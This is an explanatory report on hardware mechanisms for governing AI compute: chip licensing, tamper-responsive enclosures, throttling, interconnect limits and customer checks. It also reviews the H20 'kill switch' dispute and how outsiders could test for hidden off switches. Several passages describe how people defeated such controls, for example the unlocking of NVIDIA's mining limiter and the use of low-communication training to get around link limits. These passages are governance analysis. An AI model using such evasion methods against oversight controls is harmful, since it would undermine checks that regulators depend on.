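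Petrie designed the security blocks mainly against the middle group, such as a secret project with $1 billion trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. To catch flaws introduced in manufacturing, Petrie suggests taking apart a sample of finished chips and comparing them with the approved design.

Specialists are cautious about claims that a chip is tamper-proof. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a hardware security expert who said that the security community had broken the guarantees of every dedicated security module it had got hold of. Several of the experts consulted for the paper nevertheless thought that adding such modules would improve security. A module that takes months to break can still be useful if the attack works on only one chip at a time.

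Another answer is an enclosure that reacts when someone opens it. O'Gara and colleagues describe surrounding the hardware with a fine electrical mesh that detects a break. The chip could then delete the key it needs to start, blow fuses, or even ignite a thin reactive layer that destroys the circuits.

Most research on such enclosures concerns smart cards and other small devices, but an AI chip gives off hundreds of watts of heat that the enclosure must let out. An enclosure also keeps out the technicians who repair faulty hardware. False alarms would also be a problem in a large cluster. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every ten years, a training run on 1,024 separately enclosed chips would have one about every three and a half days.

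Sensors also need electricity, so an attacker might wait until the chip is unplugged. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a battery, or an enclosure whose physical irregularities generate the chip's secret key. Opening the enclosure would change the irregularities and make the key impossible to recover, even with the power off.

#### Keeping time

A licence that expires on a fixed date needs a clock that runs while the chip is unplugged and that the owner can't set back. Both of Petrie's designs use counters instead. The firmware version counts clock cycles, which roughly measure how long the chip has been switched on, and the security blocks count operations.

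An attacker might then try to interfere with the counter. Chips probably have several internal clocks, so the firmware could check whether they disagree. Petrie notes that this deters cheating only if a failed check brings a penalty, such as cancelling the rest of the licence.

Counting doesn't track the date, however, so unused licences don't expire and stockpiling them is a problem for the firmware version. The nonces in the security blocks prevent stockpiling by making each licence valid for only one particular request.

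#### Storing the keys

In both of Petrie's main designs, the chip stores only a public key, so an attacker who reads it learns nothing useful. An attacker who replaced the key could issue licences, so the chip has to protect it from changes. The firmware version keeps the key inside the signed firmware. In the security blocks, the key is part of the wiring, which makes it very hard to alter but also prevents the authority from replacing it after manufacture.

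A permanent key is risky if someone later breaks the signature method, perhaps with a quantum computer. Petrie suggests using several kinds of block on the same chip, each with a different method. One kind uses no cryptography and instead shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority. Each monthly licence has to supply 50 of those bits. Petrie calculates that even after five years of licences, guessing a valid one would take about a year.

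The authority's private keys are harder to look after than anything on the chip. If someone steals one, the thief can issue unlimited licences. If the authority loses them all, every chip stops permanently. Petrie recommends backups in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several organisations must sign each licence. Requiring more signatures makes theft harder but also creates more ways for a renewal to be late.

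#### Losing the connection

Petrie proposes licences that last for days, which would give an owner time to repair a broken connection. Satellite links could serve as a backup, or someone could carry the nonces and licences on a storage device.

A power cut is harder to handle because the security blocks restart with no allowance and new nonces, so licences issued before the cut no longer work. A data centre that lost power and its network together would stay shut until someone reached the authority. The firmware version handles this better because the chip can store spare licences, but each spare lets a stolen chip run longer.

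Ordinary software faults may cause more trouble than disasters. The known issues in NVIDIA's current vGPU documentation include licensing that fails after a driver upgrade, clients that may not get a licence when they connect through a proxy, and licences that stay checked out after someone cuts a machine's power. An unlicensed vGPU machine has 24 hours before CUDA stops, so an administrator can often fix the fault in time. Petrie's security blocks have no grace period because they start with an allowance of zero.

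### What existing chips could do, and when new ones might arrive

A firmware update can add rules to a chip but not circuits, so the table separates the parts of a licensing scheme that an update could add from those that need new circuits.

| Part of the scheme | On chips already sold | With a new design |
|---|---|---|
| Licence check and cycle counter | Possible if the chip has the security features Petrie lists | Possible, with better protection |
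| Record of used licences | Limited by the number of spare fuses | About 2,000 bits would cover daily licences for five years |
| Meter that resists its owner | Doubtful, since the existing counters are for debugging | Possible, but needs development |
| Thousands of independent checks | Impossible | Possible on paper |
| Enclosure that reacts to tampering | Perhaps around a server or rack | Possible around the chip as well |

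#### Ansari's ratings

Ansari's 2026 taxonomy grades each mechanism on a four-step scale. The third step, "requires R&D", means the mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Legal licensing and reporting, without special hardware | Currently deployable |
| Attestation and licensing built on today's confidential computing | Near-term |
| The same, but able to resist a state | Requires R&D |
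| Compute licences that hardware enforces | Requires R&D |
| Hardware off switches | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowing or disabling | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |
| Approval of a training run by several parties' cryptographic keys | Speculative |

Ansari ran no laboratory tests and rated each mechanism by its most advanced publicly documented form, so the ratings would miss anything a chip company had built in private. There is also less evidence than the number of entries suggests, because one untested design, Petrie's security blocks, supports parts of the ratings for on-chip metering, cryptographic licensing and hardware off switches.

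Ansari's stated rule was to adopt the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The taxonomy quotes a source that calls remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative", yet it places this mechanism in the two middle categories. Applying the rule more strictly would have lowered the rating.

The rating could arguably also be higher. NVIDIA's vGPU licensing already slows an unlicensed machine and then stops its CUDA programs, so remote slowing is an established product when the customer isn't trying hard to defeat it. "Requires R&D" is fair only for a version that could withstand a determined owner. A government that wanted licences for cooperative cloud companies could probably have them much sooner than the table suggests.

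#### Lead times

In a 2024 paper, Petrie expected a hardware version to reach new chips in two to four years. Ansari's estimate, given earlier, was 18 months to four years for development and then about four years for the chips to spread. If a company started at the end of 2026, its chips would therefore be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a technical report on the guarantee processor, argued that the design would be most useful if it could be deployed by 2027.

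Commercial pressure could lengthen these times. The licence check would be built into a chip that customers buy for its speed, so a security problem in the check could delay the whole product. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives this as a reason to put verification hardware in a separate device. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design AI chips, and each design would need its own version of the check.

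O'Gara and colleagues assume that an accelerator lasts about three years, so most of today's chips should be out of use before the new ones are common. An owner who expected the next generation to need a licence might keep the old chips running longer.

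## Could a chip restrict training, or one program, and leave other work alone?

Most of the licences and off switches described so far act on a whole chip. A narrower restriction would stop forbidden work and leave everything else running. It could target a kind of computation (such as training), a scale of computation (such as a job on thousands of GPUs), or a particular user or program.

A chip can slow down one kind of computation if it looks different from all other work. Cryptocurrency mining did, but training often doesn't. Limits on the scale of a computation depend largely on the cables between chips, and a provider can stop a specific customer without relying on the chip.

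### A limiter for cryptocurrency mining

NVIDIA has already sold chips that slow down one kind of computation. In early 2021, people who mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up NVIDIA's gaming GPUs, which were good at repeating the fixed calculation that mining required. NVIDIA announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the driver for a new card, the RTX 3060, would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about 50%. The company also launched a separate line of cards for miners.

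Ethereum mining was easy to recognise. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070*, explained that memory speed limited the calculation and that nearly all its memory accesses were random. Games and most other programs behave differently. Smith hadn't seen NVIDIA's mining limiter slow anything else on the RTX 3060.

Miners also couldn't disguise the calculation by changing it, because the rest of the Ethereum network would have rejected the results. A company training an AI model can rewrite its program however it likes, as long as the model still learns.

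Protecting the limiter was harder than detecting the mining. When the RTX 3060 launched, *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021) warned that one altered driver could remove the limit from every card. An NVIDIA spokesman replied that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented this, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*. NVIDIA then released a driver for developers that left out part of the limiter by mistake, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*.

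In May 2021, NVIDIA extended the limiter to newly made cards of three other models, using firmware that did not work with older drivers. It could do little to limit cards it had already sold, because their owners could keep using their old drivers.

Miners eventually defeated the limiter. In May 2022, the mining software company NiceHash said it could fully unlock some cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022). NVIDIA dropped the limiter later that year, about a month after Ethereum stopped relying on GPUs. By then, the limiter was mostly or entirely ineffective, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022).

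### Slowing one phase of inference

A chip could also slow a program without recognising it, by withholding a resource it needs. Ma and Forzani tested this idea at Princeton University in a detailed simulation of an A100 (*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, 2026). They wanted a milder response to a dangerous AI system than shutting down the chip, which would also stop any harmless work on it.

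A language model answers a request by first processing the whole prompt at once, then generating the answer one token at a time. During prompt processing, the GPU does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data and reuses much of that data from its cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. During generation, it does little arithmetic on each piece and spends much of its time waiting for the next piece to arrive.

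The researchers restricted different parts of the simulated chip and measured how much each phase slowed down. The table shows the strongest restriction they tried in each case.

| Restriction | Speed lost in prompt processing | Speed lost in token-by-token generation |
|---|---|---|
| Cache takes 8 times as long to respond | 3% | 80% |
| Cache has 1/8 of its normal size | 80% | 3% |
| Cache sends data at 1/8 of its normal rate | 66% | 19% |
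| Cores can use 1/8 of the access points to their local memory | 63% | 17% |
| Chip's internal network runs at 1/8 of its normal clock speed | 87% | 59% |

An 80% loss of speed means the work takes five times as long. A slower cache barely affects prompt processing, because the GPU has other calculations to do while it waits. It slows token generation more, because there is much less other work to do. A smaller cache slows prompt processing more than token generation, because prompt processing reuses more of the cached data.

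The extra hardware would be tiny. Each of the first four restrictions needs at most about 10,700 flip-flops (circuits that store one bit each) on a chip with tens of billions of transistors. The designs adapt methods chipmakers already use. Intel, for example, sells processors that can reserve parts of a cache for important programs.

The controls also act quickly. Each one changes its setting in one clock cycle. Prompt processing then takes about 5,000 cycles to settle at its new speed when the chip restricts local memory, and about 80,000 when it shrinks the cache, because old data stays in the cache until new data replaces it. The paper converts 80,000 cycles to about 50 milliseconds, but at its stated clock speed of 1,410 MHz they take about 57 microseconds. The researchers couldn't show the settling time for generation in the same way.

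#### How selective the controls are

Ma and Forzani also ran six programs unrelated to language models, including graphics and scientific computing. The three cache controls slowed them much less than the targeted phase of inference. The local-memory control was also selective, except that it badly affected one physics simulation. Switching off some of the GPU's cores slowed nearly everything.

The controls can't distinguish between programs, so this selectivity comes from differences in what the programs need. If two tenants ran language models on the same GPU, a slower cache would affect both. Intel's version can treat programs differently, but the Princeton design omits this feature and shrinks the cache for the whole GPU.

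The effect also depends on how many tokens a provider processes at once. A service can process many users' requests together, and as the number of tokens rises, its calculations increasingly resemble prompt processing. In the simulation, the delay control lost its advantage somewhere between 512 and 1,024 tokens at a time. A control set up for a small service might therefore have little effect on a busy one.

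The study tested only inference, so it doesn't show that a chip could block training. Training processes long passages of text at once, much as a model processes a prompt, so a smaller cache would probably slow both. Shrinking the cache would therefore be a poor way to stop training while still letting users send long documents to a chatbot.

The chip would also need a signal to apply the restriction. The researchers suggest either a detector on the chip or a signed command from a trusted authority, but they didn't build or test either. They also assume that nobody can alter the chip's circuits.

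### Why training is hard to single out

A GPU receives a job as a long series of small programs, many of which multiply tables of numbers. A multiplication doesn't show whether it is being used to answer a customer or to improve a model. Classifiers have recognised training by its distinctive stages with high accuracy in laboratory tests, but those stages may be only part of a training run.

Reinforcement learning, a common way to improve a model after its initial training, shows why:

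1. The model generates several answers to each problem. This is ordinary inference.
2. A program scores the answers, for example by running the computer code that the model wrote.
3. The training program works out how to change the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely.
4. The updated model generates the next set of answers.

Only the third step looks like conventional training. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the developer trains on every answer, generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic.

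Generation can still take most of the GPU time, because the GPUs spend much of the generation phase waiting for data. If they reached 10% of their peak speed during generation and 40% during training, generation would take 57% of the GPU time. The share would be higher if the developer discarded some of the answers before training.

A developer can also put the two kinds of work on separate machines. Some GPUs would then only generate answers, and their calculations would look like those of a chatbot service. A restriction that exempted inference would exempt these GPUs too, even though they were helping to train a model. An inspector would have to find out where the answers went to distinguish these GPUs from ones running a chatbot.

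### What a small error rate does to honest users

Suppose a cloud company runs 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are forbidden. Its detector catches 99% of the forbidden jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Forbidden jobs | Permitted jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The detector misses only one forbidden job, but about 91% of its alarms are false. Permitted jobs are so numerous that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber all the forbidden ones.

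Employees may be able to review all 1,098 alarms. If the chip stops jobs automatically instead, it will stop ten honest customers' jobs for every forbidden job it catches. Suppose each wrongly stopped job uses 64 GPUs and takes two hours to clear. The 999 false alarms would waste about 128,000 GPU-hours, even if no job lost any progress.

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 100 wrong flags, so roughly half of the alarms would be correct. Adding a second check could help more. If it had the first check's original error rates and made its mistakes independently, both checks would flag about 98 forbidden jobs and 10 permitted ones. But two detectors that read the same power and memory figures would probably make many of the same mistakes. A customer's identity or declared purpose would be more useful as a second check because it comes from a different source.

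The mining limiter could act automatically because Ethereum mining was distinctive and a mistake would only have slowed a game. A false alarm in a data centre could delay a hospital's work or stop a month-long training run. Using an AI-training detector to start an investigation would be safer than letting it control the chip.

### Limiting how many chips work together

Even a perfect training detector would flag a hospital adapting a small model to its own records. A rule about dangerous AI would more likely concern very large training runs, which today need thousands of chips with fast connections between them. Restricting those connections could make large runs impractical without the chip having to recognise training.

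In the "fixed set" proposal, which Kulp and colleagues published in 2024, a chip would have fast links only to an approved group of other chips, often called a pod, and slow links to everything else. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) quotes one purpose of the proposal as preventing "many consumer device-chips from being aggregated into a supercomputer". O'Gara and colleagues describe a more flexible version, in which a regulator could adjust the number of connected chips or the total speed of their links.

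Training needs far more communication than inference. In ordinary training, groups of GPUs work on different data and then combine the changes they have calculated for the model. For a model with 70 billion parameters, those changes take up 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter. A chatbot mostly sends text, at about four bytes per token, so 100,000 tokens a second come to 0.4 megabytes a second, which a household connection could carry.

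A 1-gigabit-per-second link would therefore be ample for the chatbot but would take almost 19 minutes to carry 140 GB. A 400-gigabit-per-second data-centre link would take 2.8 seconds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests setting the limit so that a large training run takes, for example, 100 times as long.

Under the proposal, inspectors would have to check that nobody had added cables. The paper suggests doing this through random visits, security cameras and monitoring of the supply of networking equipment. A chip might instead report its own connections or enforce limits on them, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists both as unsolved problems. Ansari notes that fixed-set restrictions don't yet exist in AI chips and that no published analysis shows what speed limit would work.

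#### Training over slow links

Developers can reduce the need for fast links by letting each group of GPUs train its own copy of the model for many steps before they combine the results. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication Training) is one family of such methods. The table shows the effect, assuming each step takes ten seconds of computing and the GPUs wait during every exchange.

| Link between pods | How often they exchange changes | Average time per step |
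|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second | Every step | 12.8 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | Every step | 1,130 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | Every 500 steps | 12.2 seconds |

The slow link makes ordinary training about 88 times slower. If the copies of the model exchange data only every 500 steps, the slowdown disappears in this simplified example. In practice, the method would still have a drawback, because the model may learn less from each step when the copies drift apart.

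Ansari reports that decentralised training has reached 10 billion parameters. The GPUs training one such model, INTELLECT-1, ran at 36–41% of their peak speed, about the same as the 38–43% that Meta reported for its much larger Llama 3 405B in a conventional cluster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* warns that fixed sets may quickly become less effective as decentralised training methods improve.

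Memory is a stronger obstacle than link speed. With DiLoCo, each pod normally has to hold a complete copy of the model and everything else that training needs. At 16 bytes per parameter, a pod of eight 80 GB GPUs can train a model with at most 40 billion parameters. Larger models would have to be split between pods, which would need to exchange data within every training step.

#### A design for very large models

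Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* combines both obstacles. The company proposes grouping GPUs into pods of 72, just enough to run today's biggest models, and giving each pod an outside connection of 1 gigabit per second. A router would send each request to a random pod, so that pods couldn't easily pass data to one another.

Lucid Computing assumes that a leading model has 6 trillion parameters and considers an attempt to train one ten times as large. The training data held in memory would fill at least 36 pods. The company estimates that the restrictions would multiply the GPU-hours needed for the run by at least 350, even if the developer used the best published methods for slow links.

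That figure is weak evidence because an AI model generated the analysis behind it, and the company hasn't yet built the system or let anyone attack it. The penalty also depends on the connection's speed limit. At 10 gigabits per second, the factor of 350 would fall to 35.

The design is also less effective against smaller models. Each pod has 13.5 TB of fast memory, enough to train a model with about 840 billion parameters at 16 bytes each. A developer could put a full copy of such a model in every pod and use DiLoCo to train across pods. The design might therefore help enforce an agreement not to build models much larger than today's, but it wouldn't prevent training in general.

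Reinforcement learning would be partly restricted. The pods could easily send out generated answers, which are only text, but each pod would also need the model's new parameters after an update. At 1 gigabit per second, receiving them would take 19 minutes for a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits, and more than 13 hours for a 6-trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits.

Honest users would lose some freedom too. The pods would accept only inference requests, so developers couldn't use them to adapt a small model, debug a program interactively or run a web search from inside the pod. With random routing, each new message in a conversation would have to include all the earlier ones. A model too big for one pod would run very slowly. A provider that mainly sells chatbot services could probably work within these limits, but a university cluster couldn't.

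### Stopping a named program or customer

A chip could block particular programs by checking each program's hash against a list of forbidden hashes. This would catch only exact copies, because any small change to a program gives it a new hash. A rule that the chip runs only approved programs would be much harder to get round, but someone would have to approve every program, and AI researchers change theirs many times a day. An approved program for running models could also run harmful models.

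Recognising a particular customer is even harder for a chip, because nothing in a calculation identifies who ordered it. A licence can be tied to a specific chip, so refusing the licence works if the target owns that chip. If the chip is in a rented server, refusal would stop whoever was renting it, and the target could move to another machine.

The cloud provider has information that the chip lacks about which account rents each machine, and it can close the account or refuse to renew a contract. The Malaysian landlord needed no special chip feature to end its contract with Megaspeed. A contract can also ban a particular use, but the provider then has to find out about a breach, perhaps from an audit, a complaint or the press.

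Governments can strengthen this by requiring providers to check who their customers are. Ansari describes checks that cover a company's real owners, its key staff and the stated purpose of the work. Executive Order 14110 required the US Commerce Department to propose rules for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud providers, but the government revoked the order before any of these rules took effect.

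A provider can also limit the scale of a customer's computing by tracking chip-hours in its billing records, without seeing any code or data. Ansari cites a proposal by Egan and Heim under which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approached a legal threshold. At 40% of peak speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million H100-hours. The 30-day run on 1,024 chips in the earlier example would take about 737,000.

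A customer can evade such limits by dividing its work among several providers or opening accounts through other companies. A company that owns its servers has no account to suspend. Its suppliers can refuse to sell it more chips or provide repairs and software updates, but the chips it already has will keep working.

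## Do AI chips on sale already contain a hidden off switch?

In July 2025, China's internet regulator suggested that NVIDIA's H20 chip might contain a hidden off switch. The regulator published no technical evidence, and NVIDIA denied the claim. Outsiders can test a chip for many kinds of hidden function, but no practical test can rule out all of them.

### What the regulator said

NVIDIA designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The US government restricted its sale in April 2025 but later relented, and in July NVIDIA said it would resume selling the chip in China. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned the company.

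Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) includes a translation of the notice. The CAC said it was concerned because US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and because unnamed American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. The CAC told NVIDIA to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting material.

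Neither reason is evidence about the H20 itself. If lawmakers were asking for a tracking feature, they presumably thought the chips lacked one. The remark about mature technology may just mean that NVIDIA knows how to build such functions. The CAC cited no test, firmware version or incident.

Some news reports made the claim sound firmer. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) described the tracking and shutdown technologies as "built into the chip". TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) used a translation in which the experts had revealed that the chips "have" these technologies.

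According to Geopolitechs, a summons isn't a penalty under Chinese law, and any fine that followed would be at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for a company. The greater risk for NVIDIA was a formal security review. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in May 2023, and some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove its products.

### The denial and what followed

NVIDIA replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. In an August post, its chief security officer, David Reber, also denied that they had kill switches or spyware. The post covers all NVIDIA chips but doesn't mention the H20 or China. It recommends independent validation as good security practice but cites no outside examination of the H20 and gives no test results. Much of it argues that nobody should build off switches, which is a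 separate question from whether they exist.

State media were not satisfied, and the *People's Daily* asked for "convincing security proofs", according to Notebookcheck's *China linked social media account escalates criticism of Nvidia H20 AI chips*. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, implied that the H20 had hardware backdoors that could shut it down remotely. The account also called the chip outdated and bad for the environment, and said consumers could choose not to buy it, GDN Online reported.

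Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). By May 2026, Beijing was blocking sales of the H20 and the more powerful H200. These restrictions don't show that anyone found a backdoor, since a government might avoid a foreign chip for sensitive work simply because it can't check the chip thoroughly.

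No public evidence supported the accusation in August 2025, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Almost a year later, The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* (2026) still described the regulators as concerned that the chips could pose security risks.

### Four claims that people confuse

People on both sides of the dispute tend to treat four claims as one: that NVIDIA could add an off switch to its chips, that the chips have features an off switch could use, that they have a documented off switch, and that they have a hidden one.

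#### NVIDIA could add an off switch

NVIDIA could very likely add an off switch to its future chips through firmware, and may be able to add one to existing chips, since they accept only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Petrie's untested designs show how such a switch might work.

Bill Foster, a Democratic member of Congress and former physicist, told *MIT Technology Review* that NVIDIA representatives had admitted they could add location tracking to the company's AI chips but avoided promising this in writing, according to ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, an Israeli report from November 2026. The claim rests on Foster's account of closed meetings, and it concerns tracking rather than shutdown.

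Foster also plans a bill that would require a chip to check for a valid licence before it runs. The Chinese technology site 快科技 covered this plan under a headline meaning roughly "Chips with trackers, switched off on command" (快科技's *芯片装追踪说关就关！美议员逼宫英伟达* (2026)). A summary published with the article describes signal-based location checks as the way to shut chips down remotely. ynet explains that such a check only reveals smuggling afterwards and can't disable the chip.

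#### The chips have features an off switch could use

Experts say AI chips already contain much of the technology needed for tracking, according to Thubron's *Nvidia says no backdoors, kill switches, or spyware in its chips*.

heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* describes the H20 as a slimmed-down H100. It therefore presumably shares the H100's unique secret key, its security processors and its rule against unsigned firmware. It must also have circuits for slowing itself down when it gets too hot. An off switch could use all of these, but they also have ordinary purposes, such as keeping out malware and preventing damage. Their presence doesn't show that NVIDIA has built an off switch.

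#### The chips have a documented off switch

NVIDIA has openly restricted some of its products. It announced the mining limiter in advance, and it documents in its vGPU manuals when an unlicensed virtual machine loses CUDA. The owner of a GPU server can also slow the chips through the driver or cut the power through the baseboard management controller. Taken literally, NVIDIA's first denial was therefore too broad, because it ruled out remote control by anyone.

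Neither these functions nor Fleet Intelligence lets NVIDIA send a shutdown command to a customer's H20. Two Chinese-language articles, 快科技's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) from mainland China and 聯合新聞網's *防走私！輝達加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* from Taiwan, explain that Fleet Intelligence is not a GPS locator or remote off switch built into the chip.

#### The chips have a hidden off switch

The public case that AI chips on sale contain a hidden off switch consists of claims from unnamed experts cited by the CAC and suggestions in state media. NVIDIA's denial carries some weight, because the company knows its own designs and would suffer badly if someone proved it had lied. But the denial isn't proof, because a company with a secret switch would probably deny it too.

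American technology companies have cooperated secretly with intelligence agencies before. According to CPO Magazine, Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks revealed that the security company RSA had accepted a $10 million contract to put a component backed by the US National Security Agency into some of its products. This makes a hidden function in a commercial product conceivable, but it isn't evidence that the H20 contains one.

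### What outsiders can test

Proving that a hidden switch exists is much easier than proving that none does. If a laboratory published a command that stopped an H20, and other laboratories reproduced the result, the dispute would be over. But a laboratory that found nothing might have looked in the wrong place. The Chinese government might also keep a discovery secret, for example to protect its methods, so the lack of a published finding is only moderate evidence that no switch exists.

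#### Network traffic

A GPU normally communicates with the outside world through its server, so a tester can record everything that enters and leaves. An unexplained message to an unfamiliar address would be suspicious even if encryption hid its contents.

Finding no such message is less informative, because a backdoor may send nothing until someone triggers it. Schneier on Security's *New VPN Backdoor* (2025) describes one that attackers placed on dozens of Juniper devices used for remote access to company networks. It did nothing until a particular "magic packet" arrived among the normal traffic, so anyone recording the traffic before then would have seen nothing unusual.

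A device could also have a connection that the tester doesn't know about. Schneier on Security's *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* relays a Reuters report that undocumented communication equipment had been found in some Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries. Such equipment could bypass a firewall. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters couldn't determine how many devices had been examined. A radio on a GPU board would need an antenna, so a careful physical inspection would probably find it.

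#### Driver and firmware

The driver runs on the server's CPU, where analysts can reverse-engineer it and record what it sends to the GPU. Gu and colleagues used such recordings to work out much of the H100's start-up sequence. If the driver contained a routine for shutting down the chip, analysts would have a good chance of finding it.

The firmware inside the GPU is harder to study because most of it is closed. Analysts have found backdoors in the firmware of simpler devices. Jacob Baines of the security company VulnCheck reported one that gave outsiders full control of routers made by the Chinese company Zbtlink, according to TechRadar's *Another top router maker accused of firmware having backdoors*. Zbtlink called it an after-sales maintenance feature and denied any malicious intent, but withdrew the firmware. The analysis did not settle why the backdoor was there.

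More about an AI chip is unexplained, such as the purpose of the H100 control addresses that still respond in confidential mode. These addresses may well be harmless, but an outsider can't confirm that from the documentation.

#### The circuits themselves

An off switch built into the silicon would be the hardest kind to find. One of Petrie's licence-checking blocks, for example, would use at most one in every two million of an H100's transistors. To look for it, a laboratory would have to strip the chip layer by layer, which would destroy the chip and still leave the laboratory unsure about others. The laboratory would also have no approved design to compare the chip with.

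Trial and error wouldn't work either. If the circuit responds to one secret 64-bit number, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possibilities. A tester who tried a billion every second could need 585 years to find the right one.

Even a perfect map of a chip's circuits might not reveal a hidden off switch, because firmware could create one using the circuits that already slow the chip down.

#### Later updates

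A test covers only the firmware on the chip at the time. NVIDIA could sign a new version the next day, and the chip would accept it. The owner could refuse to install it, but would then also miss security fixes.

Attestation doesn't reassure an owner who distrusts NVIDIA, because it shows only that NVIDIA approved the firmware.

### Why disconnecting the chip doesn't settle the question

Cutting every data cable and radio link to a chip blocks remote commands. It also tests whether the chip needs frequent permission from NVIDIA, because a chip that did would soon stop. But an instruction already in the chip when it left the factory could also stop it.

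A timer is the simplest example. A 56-bit counter running at two billion cycles a second would take about 417 days to fill up, and storing the count would need only 56 one-bit circuits. The counter would restart whenever the power was switched off, unless the chip saved the count in permanent memory. An expiring licence would have a similar effect if the manufacturer loaded a long allowance at the factory.

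| Possible trigger | Could it stop an isolated chip? | How a tester might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Command over the network | No | Record the traffic when the command arrives |
| Count of running time | Yes | Run the chip until the count ends |
| Date taken from the server's clock | Yes | Set the clock forward |
| Licence that expires | Yes | Withhold renewals and wait |
| Instruction in a driver or firmware update | Yes, once someone installs the update | Examine the new version before installing it |

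Owners would already have discovered some timers. H20s that NVIDIA sold before the end of January 2025 could have been running for almost two years by December 2026. If they all had a one-year timer, they would have failed in large numbers, but a five-year timer could still be running.

Isolation is also impractical for a cloud company, whose customers need to reach its servers. The company can block every connection that the servers don't need, which is the usual advice for suspect equipment. Ten days before the CAC's summons, China's Ministry of State Security recommended checking device logs and watching for abnormal traffic. It also suggested that organisations with secrets to protect use Chinese chips.

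### What each side gains

NVIDIA has a lot of money at stake. It sold just over $17 billion of products in China in its 2025 financial year, mostly H20s, according to Antena 3's *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia în plină vizită a lui Jensen*, citing the *Financial Times*. If NVIDIA admitted to a hidden off switch, customers in other countries would probably lose trust in it too.

The Chinese government wants to help domestic chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon catch up, and doubts about NVIDIA's chips help them win customers. When China restricted imports of the H200 in January 2026, experts suggested that it might be promoting its own chips, worrying about security or seeking an advantage in trade talks, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026). The government could sincerely fear NVIDIA's chips and also benefit commercially from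 that fear. It had some grounds for concern, since the White House had said the week before the summons that it would explore location checks for AI chips.

American politicians and companies also have interests at stake. Foster's bill is easier to defend if NVIDIA can readily build the controls. The US semiconductor industry association, which includes NVIDIA, has called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act unworkable. None of these interests is evidence for or against a hidden off switch in the H20.

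The behaviour of Chinese buyers doesn't show it either. The Wire China found that, since 2022, at least 23 of NVIDIA's listed Chinese partners had won contracts to supply organisations that the United States has blacklisted over military ties. Some tenders specified NVIDIA chips. But the records start well before the dispute, and they don't show that every contract included NVIDIA products. A military laboratory might also believe the warning and still buy the chips, if it planned to keep them disconnected or had no good alternative.

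## What could go wrong if such controls were built in?

In its August 2025 post, NVIDIA denied that its chips have off switches and argued that nobody should build one. Its main worry is that hackers and hostile governments could take over a control meant for regulators. CPO Magazine read the post as aimed at US lawmakers considering mandatory tracking at least as much as at the backdoor allegations.

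Such a control could fail in four main ways. Someone could steal a signing key, break into the management system, stop chips by accident, or cut off a customer for political or commercial reasons. All four have happened in other computer systems.

### NVIDIA's argument and the Clipper chip

NVIDIA calls an off switch a single point of failure, meaning one part whose failure can stop everything that depends on it. Security engineers usually add several layers of protection, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces the others. Whoever controlled an off switch could bypass those layers and stop many chips at once. NVIDIA compares the switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for a buyer's parking brake.

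The post lists MRI machines, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems among the uses of NVIDIA's GPUs. The list overstates the reach of most current proposals, which cover advanced AI accelerators. A hospital's scanner would probably not need a licence, though the hospital might rent accelerators that would.

NVIDIA's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Clipper encrypted communications, but a system called key escrow let the government obtain the keys. NVIDIA writes that researchers found fundamental flaws in the system and that government access undermined users' confidence in it.

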